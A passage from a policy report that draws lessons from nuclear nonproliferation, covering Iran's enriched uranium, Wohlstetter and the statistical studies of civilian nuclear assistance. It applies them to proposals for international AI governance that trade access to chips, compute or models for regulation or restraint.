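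Iran had no obvious civilian need for uranium enriched to 60 percent. Its working power reactor, at Bushehr, runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 percent, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it* (2026), and the Tehran Research Reactor uses 20 percent fuel. But the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, as Murphy (2026) noted in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*. American intelligence agencies also judged that Iran had not begun a weapons programme, but said it had done things that "better position it to produce a nuclear device", in a passage quoted by Fortune (2025). This is close to a definition of hedging. Iran's leaders may instead have wanted the stock mainly to trade for sanctions relief, and nobody can tell which from the uranium itself.

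The strikes of June 2025 damaged Iran's enrichment plants much more than its enriched uranium. Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged the three plants known to be operating. The Institute for Science and International Security in Washington estimated that the strikes destroyed 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Iranian officials said the damage had stopped enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. But the IAEA and Western governments believed that most of the 60 percent uranium was intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Much of it had been in tunnels at Isfahan, where the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images in early 2026.

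Nobody outside Iran has been able to check the state of its enrichment programme. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and although most of the fighting has since stopped, the conflict remains unsettled. In its June report, the IAEA could give no information on the current size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. It could not count Iran's centrifuges either, because in February 2021 its inspectors lost access to the workshops that make them. As of mid-November, Iran still refused to let inspectors into the sites bombed in June 2025. Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant the day before that bombing began, but the agency does not know where the plant is or whether it holds any uranium, according to Reuters in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States wants the highly enriched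 uranium out of Iranian hands, but in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026), Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, says Iran "will not remove a single atom" of it.

The table helps explain why so many governments care about Iran's stockpile of 60 percent enriched uranium, even though bombing left its enrichment plants in ruins and knocked out most of its known centrifuges. 98 percent of the enrichment work needed for a bomb had already been done. A hidden plant with a capacity of only 500 SWU a year, a tenth of the size assumed in the table, could enrich enough of this uranium for one bomb in about twelve weeks. Iran would first have to recover the uranium, and the strikes also damaged its plant for converting uranium between chemical forms, so the real delay could be much longer. Nobody can say how much longer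 without an inspection.

### Japan

Japan has been able to build a bomb for decades but has never built one. It has an enrichment plant, experience of reprocessing, tonnes of separated plutonium and a large engineering industry. Between mid-1968 and spring 1976, by Wohlstetter's figures, the United States sent Japan 104 kilograms of separated plutonium for research and 697 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The plutonium alone was enough for 13 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

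Wohlstetter thought Japan might decide in the 1980s or 1990s to build an advanced nuclear arsenal, but it didn't. The usual explanations are the American promise to defend Japan, public opposition to nuclear weapons after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the fuel and trade Japan would lose if it built them. All are plausible, and it is hard to say which matters most. Japan also accepts the IAEA's wider inspections under an Additional Protocol, so other governments have more reason to believe its declarations than Iran's.

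This doesn't quite prove that Japan is not hedging. A few Japanese politicians have described the civilian nuclear industry as a deterrent in its own right, and a government that wanted to keep the option of a bomb would need to change little. Japan's position also creates a problem for the rest of the system, because other states ask for the same treatment. Wohlstetter noted in 1976 that South Koreans were already complaining that the United States allowed Japan to reprocess but refused them.

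### Approaching the bomb within the rules

Wohlstetter argued that inspectors were watching for the wrong thing. Safeguards are meant to detect diversion, when a state takes material out of peaceful use. But designing a bomb's mechanism may be legal, and no inspection agreement prevents it. Article II of the NPT forbids making a weapon, but parties have never agreed exactly where manufacture begins. A state may also legally stockpile separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium for its reactors. A state that does both can come within days or hours of a weapon before it diverts anything. Inspectors may then detect the diversion promptly but still too late for anyone to act.

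He compared non-nuclear states with the United States in the spring of 1947, when its plutonium bombs were stored in crates as parts. A skilled team would have needed several days to assemble one, and the United States had no such team. In 1976, a non-nuclear state could legally get closer to a bomb than that.

He added that the state need not have planned this. It could build its nuclear industry for honest reasons and decide later whether to make a bomb. By then it would already have paid for the reactors and separation plants, and the bomb material would cost very little extra. This weakens any scheme that relies on screening recipients for bad intentions at the start.

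Wohlstetter also disputed the comforting belief that plutonium from power reactors was useless for weapons. Fuel that stays in a reactor for a long time builds up plutonium-240, which can set a bomb off too early and reduce the explosion. Wohlstetter cited a memorandum that Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of the wartime bomb project, wrote after the first test in 1945. Oppenheimer put the chance that the plutonium bomb would yield less than 1,000 tons of TNT at about 2 percent, and expected the yield not to fall much below 1,000 tons unless a part failed. Impure plutonium makes such a low yield more likely, but the explosion would still kill people over nearly a square mile.

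Wohlstetter wanted supplier states to agree that other states would not hold dangerous material at all, instead of checking that nobody diverted it. He wanted permitted activities kept far enough from a bomb that a violation would leave time to respond. This revived part of a 1946 American plan, which the Soviet Union rejected. The plan would have put every dangerous activity under an international owner, because its drafters thought inspection alone was unworkable.

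An obvious objection is that most states that could build a bomb have not done so, and Wohlstetter himself supplied much of the evidence. After the Second World War, the chemist Harold Urey expected as many as half a dozen nuclear powers within five years. A study from around 1960 suggested that ten more could emerge in the next five years. Yet only three more countries tested a device in the 22 years after Britain's first test. The forecasters had ranked countries by technical competence, and Wohlstetter concluded that political will mattered more. He thought alliances had kept demand for the bomb low, but he worried that as states came closer to being able to build one, a weaker motive would be enough for them to do so.

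Inspection also does more than Wohlstetter's argument allows. Before the strikes, the IAEA had verified 432.9 of Iran's estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, so other governments could watch the stock grow and had plenty of time to respond. But they had not agreed at what point they would do so. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations over undeclared material and activities and poor cooperation. The 60 percent uranium did not in itself violate the safeguards agreement, which sets no ceiling on enrichment. Wohlstetter was right that a state could accumulate such material without breaking the rules by doing so. The attacks that followed the board's finding left inspectors unable to monitor the material.

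The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran, the United States and five other powers did set a ceiling. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched material. Together with limits on centrifuges, these caps were meant to keep Iran's breakout time at about a year. Inspectors confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began to exceed them the following year. An AI agreement could likewise limit what a recipient may accumulate as well as what it may build. Its drafters would need a way to measure how much of the work of building a forbidden model has already been done in building a permitted one, and AI has no accepted equivalent of the SWU.

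## Did civilian nuclear assistance spread weapons?

Cases such as India's show how civilian assistance can lead to a weapon, but not how often. To find out, political scientists have compared most of the world's countries year by year, and their results look contradictory.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) concludes that peaceful nuclear help of almost any kind makes weapons more likely. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) looks only at a narrow class of help, such as enrichment plants, and finds a large effect. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) finds that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or get the bomb. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. The rest comes from the harder problem that governments that want weapons may seek nuclear help.

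### From training courses to enrichment plants

Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. This held even for help usually considered harmless, such as training nuclear scientists or supplying a research reactor, and Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. Fuhrmann's explanation is that a government that already has reactors and trained physicists can expect a weapons programme to be cheaper, so it may start one in response to a threat that would not otherwise have been enough.

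In *Atomic Assistance* (2012), Fuhrmann sorted the agreements by type and found that those on nuclear power were also associated with a higher likelihood of seeking weapons. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow extended the argument to the IAEA in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). By Miller's summary, they found that states receiving the agency's technical aid on the fuel cycle were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. This finding gives no reason to suspect that the agency's projects on cancer treatment or insect control contribute to proliferation.

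However, Miller points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor in the period the data cover. In those cases the agreement may show only that a government was interested in nuclear technology, and such a government might have sought weapons anyway.

In *Correspondence*, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) challenged Fuhrmann's article in the journal that had published it, and Fuhrmann replied. Kroenig had already published a study that defined dangerous help much more narrowly. He counted a state as receiving "sensitive" assistance only if another state helped it design or build a bomb, gave it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. This definition excludes scientific exchanges, uranium mining, fuel services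 and reactors, which are most of what people usually mean by civilian assistance.

### How much sensitive assistance matters

Twelve states qualified: China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea. Kroenig used a hazard model to compare them with the rest of a sample of 156 countries between 1945 and 2000. The model estimates the chance that a country without the bomb will acquire it in a given year, and how much each factor multiplies that chance.

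Before controlling for other factors, Kroenig found that countries that received sensitive nuclear assistance had about 28 times the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons as countries that did not. The ratio fell to eight after he controlled for income, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, it was a little over four. This last comparison is the most useful because it excludes countries that never tried to build a bomb.

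These multiples are all imprecise, because only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the whole period, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig's standard errors imply a 95 percent range of roughly 2 to 28 for the eightfold figure and 1.1 to 17 for the fourfold one. The direction of the effect is fairly secure, because both ranges stay above 1 and the result held when he removed China, Israel and Pakistan from the data one at a time.

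The histories of Israel and Pakistan make the effect easy to believe. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. Much of what they knew, such as how to stop a centrifuge from spinning out of control, is hard to write down, and inexperienced engineers without such help learn it by breaking machines.

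Still, eight of the twelve recipients have never built a bomb. Kroenig presents Egypt as a state that failed because no supplier would help it, although his own list includes French help with reprocessing in 1980.

Kroenig's category is also hard to apply to a bargain like Article IV because it combines enrichment plants with bomb designs, which nobody would call peaceful access. Israel, Pakistan and Libya received a weapon design, and all but Libya built a bomb. Kroenig lists nine other states as receiving only enrichment or reprocessing help, and of those only China and North Korea built one. (Many analysts suspect that Pakistan gave North Korea a design too.) There are too few cases to separate the effect of the plants from that of the designs, so the argument against sharing plants has to rest partly on the arithmetic of enrichment.

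### Nuclear power programmes

Miller asked a question closer to current policy: are countries that build nuclear power stations more likely to seek the bomb? His data run from 1954, when the first power reactor joined a grid, to 2000. Each observation is one country in one year. Multiplying his percentages by the number of observations gives the number of weapons programmes that began:

| Country's situation | Observations | Programmes started | Chance per year |
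|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

The top and bottom halves of the table classify the same 15 programmes in two ways. Countries with nuclear power were slightly less likely than others to start a weapons programme if only working reactors count, but more than twice as likely if reactors under construction count too.

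Most of that second difference disappeared when Miller allowed for income and industrial capacity. Countries with nuclear power then had 1.4 times the odds of starting a weapons programme, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Industrial countries are more likely to build power stations and better able to attempt a bomb, so nuclear power and weapons programmes can be correlated even if neither causes the other. Miller ran nine versions of the analysis, with different definitions and controls, and in seven of them countries with nuclear power had slightly lower odds of seeking weapons.

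A null result from 15 events is weak evidence of no effect, and Miller concedes that such rare outcomes limit what his tests can detect. A 40 percent increase in the odds would matter to a supplier, and the data can neither confirm nor rule out an increase of that size. The data do count against the older view that nuclear power is a main route to nuclear weapons. Twenty-eight countries have built, begun building or inherited power reactors without ever pursuing weapons. *Civilian Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons Programs* (Bunn 2001) reaches a similar conclusion from the country-by-country record.

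Assistance might affect a country's decision to start a weapons programme differently from its ability to finish a bomb. Training could tempt a government to start, while an enrichment plant could let it finish. The evidence on finishing is even thinner. Since 1954, four of the nine countries that sought weapons alongside a nuclear power programme have succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one. North Korea is counted among the three because it had no working power reactor when it acquired the bomb. But an international consortium had briefly begun building one there, and if that counts as a power programme, the success rates become 50 percent with nuclear power and 29 percent without. Other researchers' lists of weapons programmes mostly show no advantage for countries with nuclear power, or even a disadvantage.

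### Who gets help, and who would have managed without it

All these studies face a selection problem. Suppliers don't give nuclear assistance at random, so the countries that receive it may already have been more likely to build a bomb.

One recipient, Sweden, designed its civilian programme in the late 1940s to generate power and, as a side effect, make plutonium for weapons. In five of the ten countries that have had weapons and power programmes at the same time, including Taiwan and South Korea, the weapons programme came first. A researcher who ignored this order would conclude that the reactors had led to the weapons programmes.

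Suppliers also choose which countries to help. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) found that strategic interests mattered more than money in the transfers it analysed, and that states were more willing to help a country if they shared an enemy with it. The Soviet Union helped China with enrichment and reprocessing from 1958 to 1960 partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. That threat also gave China a reason to want the bomb, so the Chinese test of 1964 cannot be attributed entirely to Soviet help. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found very little support for the idea that concern about proliferation determines who gets civilian help.

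Kroenig tried to correct for this by matching each recipient with a similar country that had received nothing. This raised the estimate to thirteen times the risk. But he could match countries only on measurable traits such as income, rivalries and alliances, not on how badly their governments wanted a bomb. Restricting the comparison to countries with weapons programmes partly addresses this, since all of them wanted a bomb to some degree, and the estimated effect there was about half as large as in the full sample.

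Selection could bias Miller's result in the other direction. Governments that invest heavily in nuclear power may care more about electricity and trade, and less about weapons, than his controls capture. Suppliers may also have refused power reactors to the countries they most suspected, which would make the remaining customers look safer. Miller looked for such refusals and found only one that succeeded, in Libya, which already had a weapons programme. He thinks both explanations are unlikely but cannot rule them out.

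Even a perfect comparison of countries that received help wouldn't show what they could have done without it. Kroenig and Miller draw nearly opposite lessons from Iraq. Kroenig uses it to show how hard it is to enrich uranium without help, because Iraq spent billions of dollars and failed with centrifuges, lasers and chemical methods before it settled on electromagnetic separation. Miller notes that Iraq worked largely in secret and was probably only a few years from a crude weapons capability when the Gulf War of 1990–91 ended the programme. American intelligence had missed it partly because analysts expected Iraq to start with a power reactor. Miller also cites research by Scott Kemp showing that a country with fairly modest technical skills can develop centrifuges by itself, and that most countries that did so escaped detection at the time. If that is right, refusing to share enrichment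 plants delays a weapons programme, perhaps by many years, but doesn't make it impossible.

### Detection and dependence on supply

Reactors give a country skills and material useful for building bombs. If they don't noticeably increase the number of bombs, something must be offsetting that advantage, and Miller suggests two political restraints as the explanation.

One is detection, because a power programme involves foreign contractors, inspectors, large buildings and regular purchases that intelligence agencies can watch. Miller checked this against 60 declassified American assessments of 15 countries that were seeking weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 percent of the assessments of countries with power programmes, and in 52 percent of the others. They were hardly more accurate about countries with power programmes, however, because they overestimated those countries'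 progress about half the time. This suggests that power programmes make outsiders more suspicious without making them much better informed, which may be enough to provoke pressure. While seeking weapons, countries with power programmes were under American nonproliferation sanctions 29 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for countries without them.

These figures have an obvious weakness, because governments choose which assessments to declassify and may keep their worst failures secret.

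The other restraint is the risk of losing supplies. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A country that gets much of its electricity from imported fuel therefore has a lot to lose if its suppliers cut it off for seeking a bomb.

Taiwan began its weapons programme before its nuclear power programme, but the power programme later gave it a reason to end the weapons work. Most officials at a 1977 meeting said that Taiwan had to accept American demands, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea was in a similar position. The United States threatened to end nuclear supplies, and Canada threatened to withhold reactors unless Seoul gave up a planned reprocessing plant.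 Both governments abandoned their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

Sweden became dependent more gradually. It had designed its civilian programme partly to support a bomb. Its early reactor designs used natural uranium and heavy water, and the United States supplied some of the heavy water on condition that it be used peacefully. By 1963 Swedish officials had worked out that reactors running on enriched American fuel would be cheaper. The United States was keeping the price of that fuel low to encourage that choice. These reactors came with American inspections and produced plutonium less suited to weapons, so the civilian programme ended up making a bomb harder to build.

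All of these governments were allies or friends of the United States, so they had other reasons to give way. Washington also threatened Taiwan and South Korea with the loss of military protection and aid, and nobody can say how much the fuel mattered by itself. Miller calls all these countries easy cases for his argument and uses them to test whether it is plausible.

France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all acquired nuclear weapons while they had power programmes. Their dependence on suppliers restrained them only as far as the suppliers were prepared to use that dependence as leverage. The United States did not threaten France with sanctions. South Africa's leaders believed that sanctions would continue because of apartheid whatever they did about the bomb. India and Pakistan faced American sanctions in the late 1970s, but Washington waived them when other interests seemed more important.

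It also requires suppliers to act together. American companies had won export sales for only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide in 2017, and Russia had become the dominant exporter. Miller advises the United States against insisting on the "gold standard" that the Emirates accepted, because a customer who dislikes it can buy from Russia, and the United States then loses its influence over the programme. He would rather discourage enrichment through quiet diplomacy and the threat of sanctions. That may work with a dependent ally, but the limit on enrichment then relies on the supplier's attention and resolve.

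### What latent capability brings

Some states acquire the means to make weapons material but never make a weapon, so counting bombs misses part of what assistance can do. In *Hedging Our Bets*, Whitlark and Mehta (2019) count 32 states that have at some time had a working enrichment or reprocessing capability. Ten acquired nuclear weapons, and another 17 had a weapons programme at some point. Only five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) had a purely civilian history. Miller counts only 17 countries that have pursued the bomb since 1954, so Whitlark and Mehta must define a weapons programme more loosely.

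In their statistical analysis, alliances, long-running rivalries and economic capacity predicted which states acquired the technology, but energy needs generally did not. This gives some reason to doubt governments that say they need an enrichment plant to produce fuel, though it doesn't prove that any particular government is insincere.

The benefits of latent capability to a state are less clear. Some scholars regard it as a "virtual deterrent", since an enemy might hesitate to attack a country that could respond by building a bomb. Whitlark and Mehta think this benefit may be overstated and find the case for bargaining power more persuasive, because a state with an enrichment plant can threaten more credibly to build a weapon and can ask an ally for more in return for holding back. West Germany did this with the United States during the Cold War. The United States has also, on average,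 been more likely to offer cooperation to latent states whose programmes are in the open, possibly to gain influence over them before they go further. Other governments may conclude that building an enrichment plant is a good way to attract such offers.

Miller accepts that power programmes have helped to spread latent capability. Of 21 countries that built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, 15 had nuclear power. He considers this imperfect but much better than 15 more nuclear-armed states, since a country without a bomb cannot start a nuclear war. But much of these countries' restraint depends on outsiders continuing to watch them and threaten sanctions.

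### Fuel, or the plant that makes it

A modest version of Kroenig's finding holds up best in these disputes. States that receive help with making weapons material, or the weapon itself, are more likely to acquire a bomb, though nobody can say with confidence by how much. Fuhrmann's broader claim about training and reactors may also be right, but it is harder to rule out that governments interested in weapons seek out those agreements. Miller's result doesn't refute Fuhrmann's claim, because it concerns power stations under safeguards, with foreign fuel and a supplier willing to cut it off, and not the whole range of nuclear cooperation.

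This evidence favours sharing products over sharing the means of production. Reactor fuel runs out, so the recipient has to return to the supplier for more. An enrichment plant removes that need and much of the supplier's influence, and it brings the state closer to weapons material. Training is harder to classify because Fuhrmann and his critics could not settle whether it makes weapons more likely.

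In an AI agreement, the closest equivalents to fuel would be computing time and answers from a supplier's model, while weights and engineering skill would stay with the recipient. But the restraint Miller describes would carry over only if the recipient depended on the supplier's models, could not easily replace them, and believed the supplier would cut it off.

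## What have AI proposals offered, and for what in return?

Since 2023, researchers and the head of one AI company have published at least seven proposals for sharing advanced AI, limiting who may build it, or both. None quite offers a state models and computing power in return for giving up frontier development. Several would reward a state for regulating its AI developers but leave it free to train frontier models. The most restrictive would halt frontier training everywhere, including in the United States and China, but would not oblige anyone to supply AI in return.

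### What can a supplier share?

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides what a supplier could share into resources, access and financial proceeds. Resources are what a country needs to build or adapt AI: compute, trained people, data and knowledge of training methods. Access means using a finished model through an application, through an API (an interface that connects a customer's software to the supplier's servers) or by downloading published weights. Financial proceeds are a share of the profits or tax revenue from AI.

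Compute is the most flexible of these, which makes it both valuable and awkward to share. The same chips can run an existing model, fine-tune it or train a new one. Suppliers keep much more control when they rent out computing time, which they can increase, reduce or withdraw, than when they ship chips. A cloud company can offer direct use of the machines, on which a skilled customer can train almost anything, or a platform with ready-made tools for building applications. Only the platform looks much like the sale of reactor fuel. Dennis and colleagues add that one resource is often of little use without the others, so a country with plenty of chips but few engineers may gain less than its supplier expects.

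In January 2025, the leading chatbots were already available in most countries, and a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. That price is at least a fifth of average income in a low-income country. Lower prices for poor countries would therefore be a real concession, although customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get them. Money is more flexible, since a government can spend it on computing time or roads, but a government that receives only money has no assurance that anyone will sell it AI.

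Dennis and colleagues also distinguish three motives for sharing: inclusive economic growth, technological self-determination (a country's ability to develop and regulate its own technology) and geopolitics. The first two are broadly matters of fairness. The third covers two aims that are easy to confuse: gaining influence, such as diplomatic support or a larger share of a growing market, and getting other states to accept safety rules or stop racing.

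Article IV is mostly an inducement, and Dennis and colleagues describe how one might work for AI. If the promise is credible, a state could gain more by cutting its own AI investment and taking a share of the benefits than by entering a risky race. They don't draft terms for this exchange, and they point out that a ban on developing competing models, which the supplier would want, could prevent the recipient from becoming technologically independent. If the supplier later broke its promise, a recipient that had planned around the benefits could be more dependent on outside help than before the deal.

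### Access in return for regulation

In O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits and preventing non-members from undermining the other two commitments. States that stood to gain most from AI would have to help provide these benefits, and recipients could choose among the kinds of help offered. O'Keefe wants likely recipients to shape the terms from the start. Some people in developing countries feel that similar international schemes, including the IAEA's, have not delivered what they promised, and China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

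In return, members would hold every frontier system developed or deployed on their territory to common safety standards. These would cover only global catastrophes, such as a pandemic engineered with AI's help or the loss of control over autonomous AI systems. O'Keefe suggests testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. Models without them would be left to national law, while rules would govern whether and how developers could deploy dangerous ones. The proposal would not stop members from training frontier models. A country without frontier developers would only have to pass the law, monitor its large computing providers and cooperate on export controls.

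O'Keefe thinks governments are unlikely to let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. The organisation would therefore set standards, and members would write them into their own laws. Its experts could carry out inspections, and members could also review one another, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international anti-money-laundering standards. Powerful members would contribute intelligence and apply diplomatic pressure. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

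Outsiders would face export controls on chips, and perhaps also on large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. The aim is to prevent them from building, buying, stealing or even using high-risk models except on conditions the members set together. In 2024, O'Keefe thought this was feasible because the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain.

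Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, makes AI chips the reward in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under the proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only if an international AI agency had found that it complied with common safeguards. The restriction would apply to fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so most electronics would be unaffected. New generations soon make older AI chips uncompetitive, so a state could not simply stockpile them before breaking the rules. A state that lost access could regain it by complying again.

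At first, the domestic rules would require developers to tell their government about frontier training runs, protect the weights from theft and report safety test results. Later, developers might need permission before training or releasing a model. Members would track chips by recording each one's owner in a registry and auditing a random sample. Belfield estimates that reports from six companies would be enough to start the registry. Chips might eventually carry hardware that confirms their location or stops them from working without authorisation.

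A compliant state could still train frontier models, and the agreement would let it buy the chips it needed to do so. Belfield compares chips to uranium, as the scarce input that governments can control, but they are more like centrifuges because they can be reused, whereas a reactor uses up its fuel. The agreement would therefore let states buy the equivalent of an enrichment plant as long as they accepted inspection. This is more permissive than the nuclear evidence would support, though chips go out of date much faster than centrifuges.

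Belfield expects some states to resent an arrangement that allows the chips to some states and not others. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, for instance, wanted many advanced chips but had no effective regulation of frontier AI when Belfield wrote in 2024. The agreement would also antagonise China, but unlike the export controls in place at the time, it would give China a way to regain access if inspectors could verify its assurances.

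Robert Trager and colleagues proposed another way to reward regulation in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions by assessing whether each government regulated AI properly, instead of inspecting each company. Certified states could refuse to export AI chips to uncertified states and ban imports of goods made there with AI. The precedents are international bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. Belfield considers this scheme different only in degree from an agency that monitors companies and data centres. In either case, a certified state gains permission to trade but would still have to pay for whatever it wanted.

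### A share in a common model

Belfield's other plan is for the United States, its allies and private companies to train frontier models together. The partners would pool money to build very large computing clusters, probably in the United States and under American security. The project could run the resulting model centrally and let users in every participating country use it through an API. Or it could transfer the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which could fine-tune the model and offer it to local customers. Inspectors would watch these licence holders for copying and for fine-tuning that gave the model dangerous capabilities.

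Belfield compares this arrangement to a central enrichment plant that sends low-enriched uranium to power stations abroad. The comparison works well if the project keeps the weights on its own servers, but less well if licence holders have them. One successful copy could then end the partner's dependence on the supplier for that model, even if the partner still wanted the next one.

Partners would contribute money, engineers, energy and parts of the chip supply chain. The expense of building a frontier model is a large part of the argument for joining. In 2024, Belfield projected that a frontier training run in 2030 could require about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and a data centre drawing five gigawatts, about as much power as a city of a million people. The infrastructure would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If that projection held, few countries could afford to build a frontier model alone.

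If the joint project went well, the partners might later sell the newest chips to it first, or only to it. Companies outside the project could then work only with older chips and smaller models, or build on the models it released. A partner country's companies would no longer be able to get the chips for frontier development, though no law would forbid it. This comes close to giving up frontier development, as in an Article IV bargain, except that the partners would also own part of the project that replaced their own.

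The partners' access would depend heavily on the US government, which Belfield expects to consult them but make the final decisions. Belfield suggests the F-35 fighter programme as a model, in which a country's financial contribution affects how soon it gets the aircraft. In a discouraging precedent, Britain and Canada contributed scientists and research to the wartime American atomic bomb project, but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

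This time the allies would have some leverage. The Netherlands and Taiwan, for example, have companies that would be hard to replace in the chip supply chain. If Washington excluded them, they could in theory contribute to a rival project, though Belfield doubts that East Asian allies would risk losing American military protection. Adversaries would be excluded because of the risk of espionage, but they might receive edited test results to reassure them. Belfield leaves open what poorer countries outside the partnership could bargain with.

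*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, describes a body with wider reach. Its Frontier AI Collaborative would be an international public-private partnership that promotes access to cutting-edge AI, especially for societies that would otherwise miss out. The Collaborative is one of four institutions in the paper, and a separate one would deal with safety standards and compliance. The Collaborative alone would therefore provide access to AI without a set requirement to accept regulation or restraint in return, although governments could add one.

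### Access in return for political support

In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI by developing it quickly, securing the supply chain and denying adversaries chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries in exchange for their support for its strategy of promoting democracy, an offer Amodei compared to Atoms for Peace. Eventually, the coalition's adversaries would be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer.

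For those adversaries, the exchange resembles Article IV, because they would stop competing over powerful AI and receive its benefits. Everyone else would give political support in return. This condition is vaguer than regulation or a limit on training, because the coalition could decide what counts as support and whether a country had given enough. The essay doesn't specify how much access recipients would get, and it doesn't describe any inspections. It presents a strategy for the supplier, and recipients would have very few specific commitments to hold the coalition to.

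Amodei's coalition would make its offer from a position of dominance, whereas Eisenhower made his after the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly. Dennis and colleagues consider a related case in which an extremely dominant United States shares AI with its rivals on restricted terms, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests are safe. The rivals would have good reason to wonder how long this arrangement would last.

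### A halt for everyone

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence with present methods, have drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) aims to stop the development of AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The researchers reject racing ahead while slowing opponents, and cite Amodei's essay as an example of that strategy. Their limits would apply to every member, including the United States and China, which would lead the coalition.

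The limits depend on training compute:

- Up to 10²² FLOP, anyone in a member state may train a model without permission.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, training needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers may use only approved methods.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.
- Further training of models that existed before the agreement is forbidden above 10²³ FLOP.

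The main ceiling is lower than the compute used to train some existing models, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Members could still use such models and fine-tune them for most local purposes. A small fine-tuning job of 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP would use less than a thousandth of the amount that requires approval.

Limits on compute alone would not be effective for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. They would therefore also restrict research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips, while encouraging work on specific applications such as drug discovery. Everyone, including the recipient, would have to give up some research as well as some models.

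To check compliance, members would move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. Training up to the approval threshold on 16 of these chips would take about a week, but reaching the main ceiling would take two years. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and verify how the monitored ones were used. If they could not tell whether chips were being used for forbidden training, the owner would have to switch them off. A hospital could therefore lose its AI service because the inspectors' methods were inadequate, even if its government had followed every rule.

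Under the draft, sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved, but sales of chip-making equipment would need the agreement of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues reason that chips last only a few years, whereas a country that joined, built a chip industry and then left could keep making them for much longer. The distinction is similar to that between supplying reactor fuel and supplying an enrichment plant.

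Non-members would normally be refused chips and equipment. They could still use models over the internet or rent computing time in member states, unless the members decided to ban that too. States could respond to an attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions and, in extreme cases, limited cyber or military attacks. Members would therefore get easier access to chips, and protection from these measures for activities the agreement allows.

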